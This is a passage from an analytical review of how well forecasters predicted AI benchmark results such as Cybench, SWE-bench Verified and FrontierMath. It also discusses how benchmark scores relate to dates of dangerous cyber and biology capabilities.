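Outdated starting scores explain part of the Cybench miss, because the survey listed 35% when a government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue question also had an outdated baseline. It listed the three AI companies' combined annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the listed figure. The same multiple of the correct figure is about $22 billion,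 still well below the actual $30.4 billion. The SWE-bench Verified result counts more directly against outdated baselines as an explanation. Early respondents saw an outdated score of 55%, which should have lowered their forecasts, but the median was still too high.

Faulty tests can make progress look late because they cap the score a model can honestly reach. Such a ceiling could explain why SWE-bench Verified ended 2025 near 81%. It can't explain the miss in *AI 2027*, because the best score was 74.5% in mid-2025 and kept rising for the rest of the year. Nor can it explain the miss in the Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath, where the outcome of 40.7% was far below any plausible ceiling.

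The last explanation is that developers put more effort into some tests than others. For forecasting, changes in effort matter more than the level of effort. Few people had tried hard on Cybench by early 2025, so easy gains remained, while teams had already tuned their software to SWE-bench Verified. This explanation fits both misses better than the others do. It fits the UK institute's cyber tasks less well, because AISI gave every model the same token budget and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still far exceeded its trends.

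The four late results under the median rule also all concern SWE-bench Verified or FrontierMath, the two benchmarks on which o3 had just scored surprisingly high. Over-reaction to o3 is a likely cause of the two crowds' misses and perhaps of the one by *AI 2027*. It doesn't explain the miss by Pimpale and colleagues, whose 17 models did not include o3 and whose curve overshot by nearly as much as the survey did.

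### Why no overall hit rate is reliable

The 25 forecasts provide much less evidence than 25 independent tests would. They concern only 15 different outcomes, and for eight of the forecasts the outcome was a GPT-4 score. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few months later, several hits would have become late results and some early results might have become hits. Three of the early results are also later points on the 2021 crowd's MATH curve, which was already wrong at its first date. Excluding these three results raises the hit rate to 50% under the interval rule and 32% under the median rule.

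Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with those on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five partly measure the same general ability. One strong model can therefore make a survey's forecasts look too cautious on every benchmark.

The effect of lead time is hard to isolate because all four forecasts made more than a year ahead were about MATH. All four missed on the early side. Prieto had more questions to work with and found that accuracy on the Metaculus tournament did not change with the time left until the answer was known.

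Contest organisers pick benchmarks that are new, hard and likely to attract developers, because a score that stays flat is uninteresting to forecast. Results on these benchmarks therefore have more chances to arrive early than results on randomly chosen ones. Publication bias could work in either direction. Developers have little reason to mention private forecasts that failed, which raises the apparent hit rate. But a crowd forecast that misses by 38 points becomes well known, while dozens of dull, accurate ones may never appear in a review, which would lower it.

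Other pooled analyses of wider sets of questions found less lopsided results. Forecasts on Prieto's 69 questions showed no overall bias, because underestimates on benchmarks offset overestimates elsewhere. The gap between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, except perhaps for economic measures. In an earlier Metaculus series he analyzed, with 34 resolved questions, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts showed no sign of bias and scored much better. That series was too small to split by subject.

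Prieto did not think the biggest surprises in his data came from papers that appeared just before the deadline and changed the answer. The MATH result of June 2022, published on the closing day, therefore looks like an exception.

All four AI outcomes in the Persuasion Tournament came on the early side of what both experts and superforecasters had forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review, similarly reports that forecasters in Steinhardt's contests underestimated progress, the Hypermind crowd most of all. The review relies on the same contests as the table above, so it adds little independent evidence.

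The *Predictions* page of the State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 of 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The similarity to the 44% in the table is a coincidence, because most of these predictions are about specific events that were unlikely to begin with, such as a company's acquisition falling through. The review points out that predicting that nothing unusual would happen would have scored well without telling readers anything.

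### From a score to a danger threshold

Forecasters who were about right on benchmarks may still be wrong about longer-range questions. The AI Futures Project writes only that the 2025 results would "naively indicate" that human-level machines are on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about human-level machines, if one of them thinks benchmark scores are weak evidence of ability at the rest of the job. Its example is Eli Lifland, whose median date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

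Forecasts of real-world outcomes missed in both directions. The survey's revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. Its respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Cotra was also far too pessimistic about revenue, while she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. Her errors were the reverse of the usual complaint that AI improves on tests faster than it becomes useful.

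The date of a dangerous capability has two parts:

date of danger = date the test is passed + lag

The lag is the time between passing the test and being able to cause the harm, and it can be negative if the test is harder than the attack. Suppose a forecaster can date the test result give or take 6 months, and the lag give or take 18 (both as standard deviations, the usual measure of spread). If the two errors are independent, the combined error is

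√(6² + 18²) = 19 months

Halving the error on the test result would only reduce this to a little over 18 months, so better score forecasts will hardly help until the lag is better understood.

In cyber, the date when models seem to cross a danger line depends on the marker used. If a developer had drawn its line at 62% on Cybench and trusted the survey, models would have crossed it about six months earlier than expected, an unwelcome but limited error. OpenAI, however, had already raised its cyber rating to medium within about three months of the survey's close. Yet in 2025, the year the best Cybench score reached 82%, AISI still reported that models struggled with multi-stage attacks on networks. By May 2026 a model had completed such an attack on a simulated company.

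Even a perfect forecast of Cybench scores could not have predicted when that last result would come. Cybench consists of separate hacking problems, so it doesn't measure how well a model can chain steps together, and a score of 82% leaves little room for further improvement to show. Forecasters would have needed earlier results from the simulated networks themselves.

In biology, both parts of the formula were wrong. The test result came more than five years earlier than forecast. The lag was longer than forecast, at least for novices, because people with access to o3 and similar models mostly could not do the laboratory work. A safety team with a rule tied to the virology test would have had almost no warning, while a team whose rule depended on novices succeeding in a laboratory would have prepared for something that had not yet happened by the summer of 2025.

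These two errors don't cancel out. The trial didn't test trained biologists, who might use a model's written advice well even if novices can't, so the lag could be much shorter for them. The experts had linked a pass on the virology test to a fivefold rise in the yearly risk of a large epidemic. That estimate includes their guess about the lag, and no result so far can settle whether it was right.

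*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that the forecasters who do best can be given more weight on distant ones. Results from the Persuasion Tournament suggest that this would change little for now. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were, so giving the accurate ones more weight would leave the group's risk estimate about the same. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and most were not about AI, so a record built on dangerous-capability tests alone might still distinguish better between forecasters.
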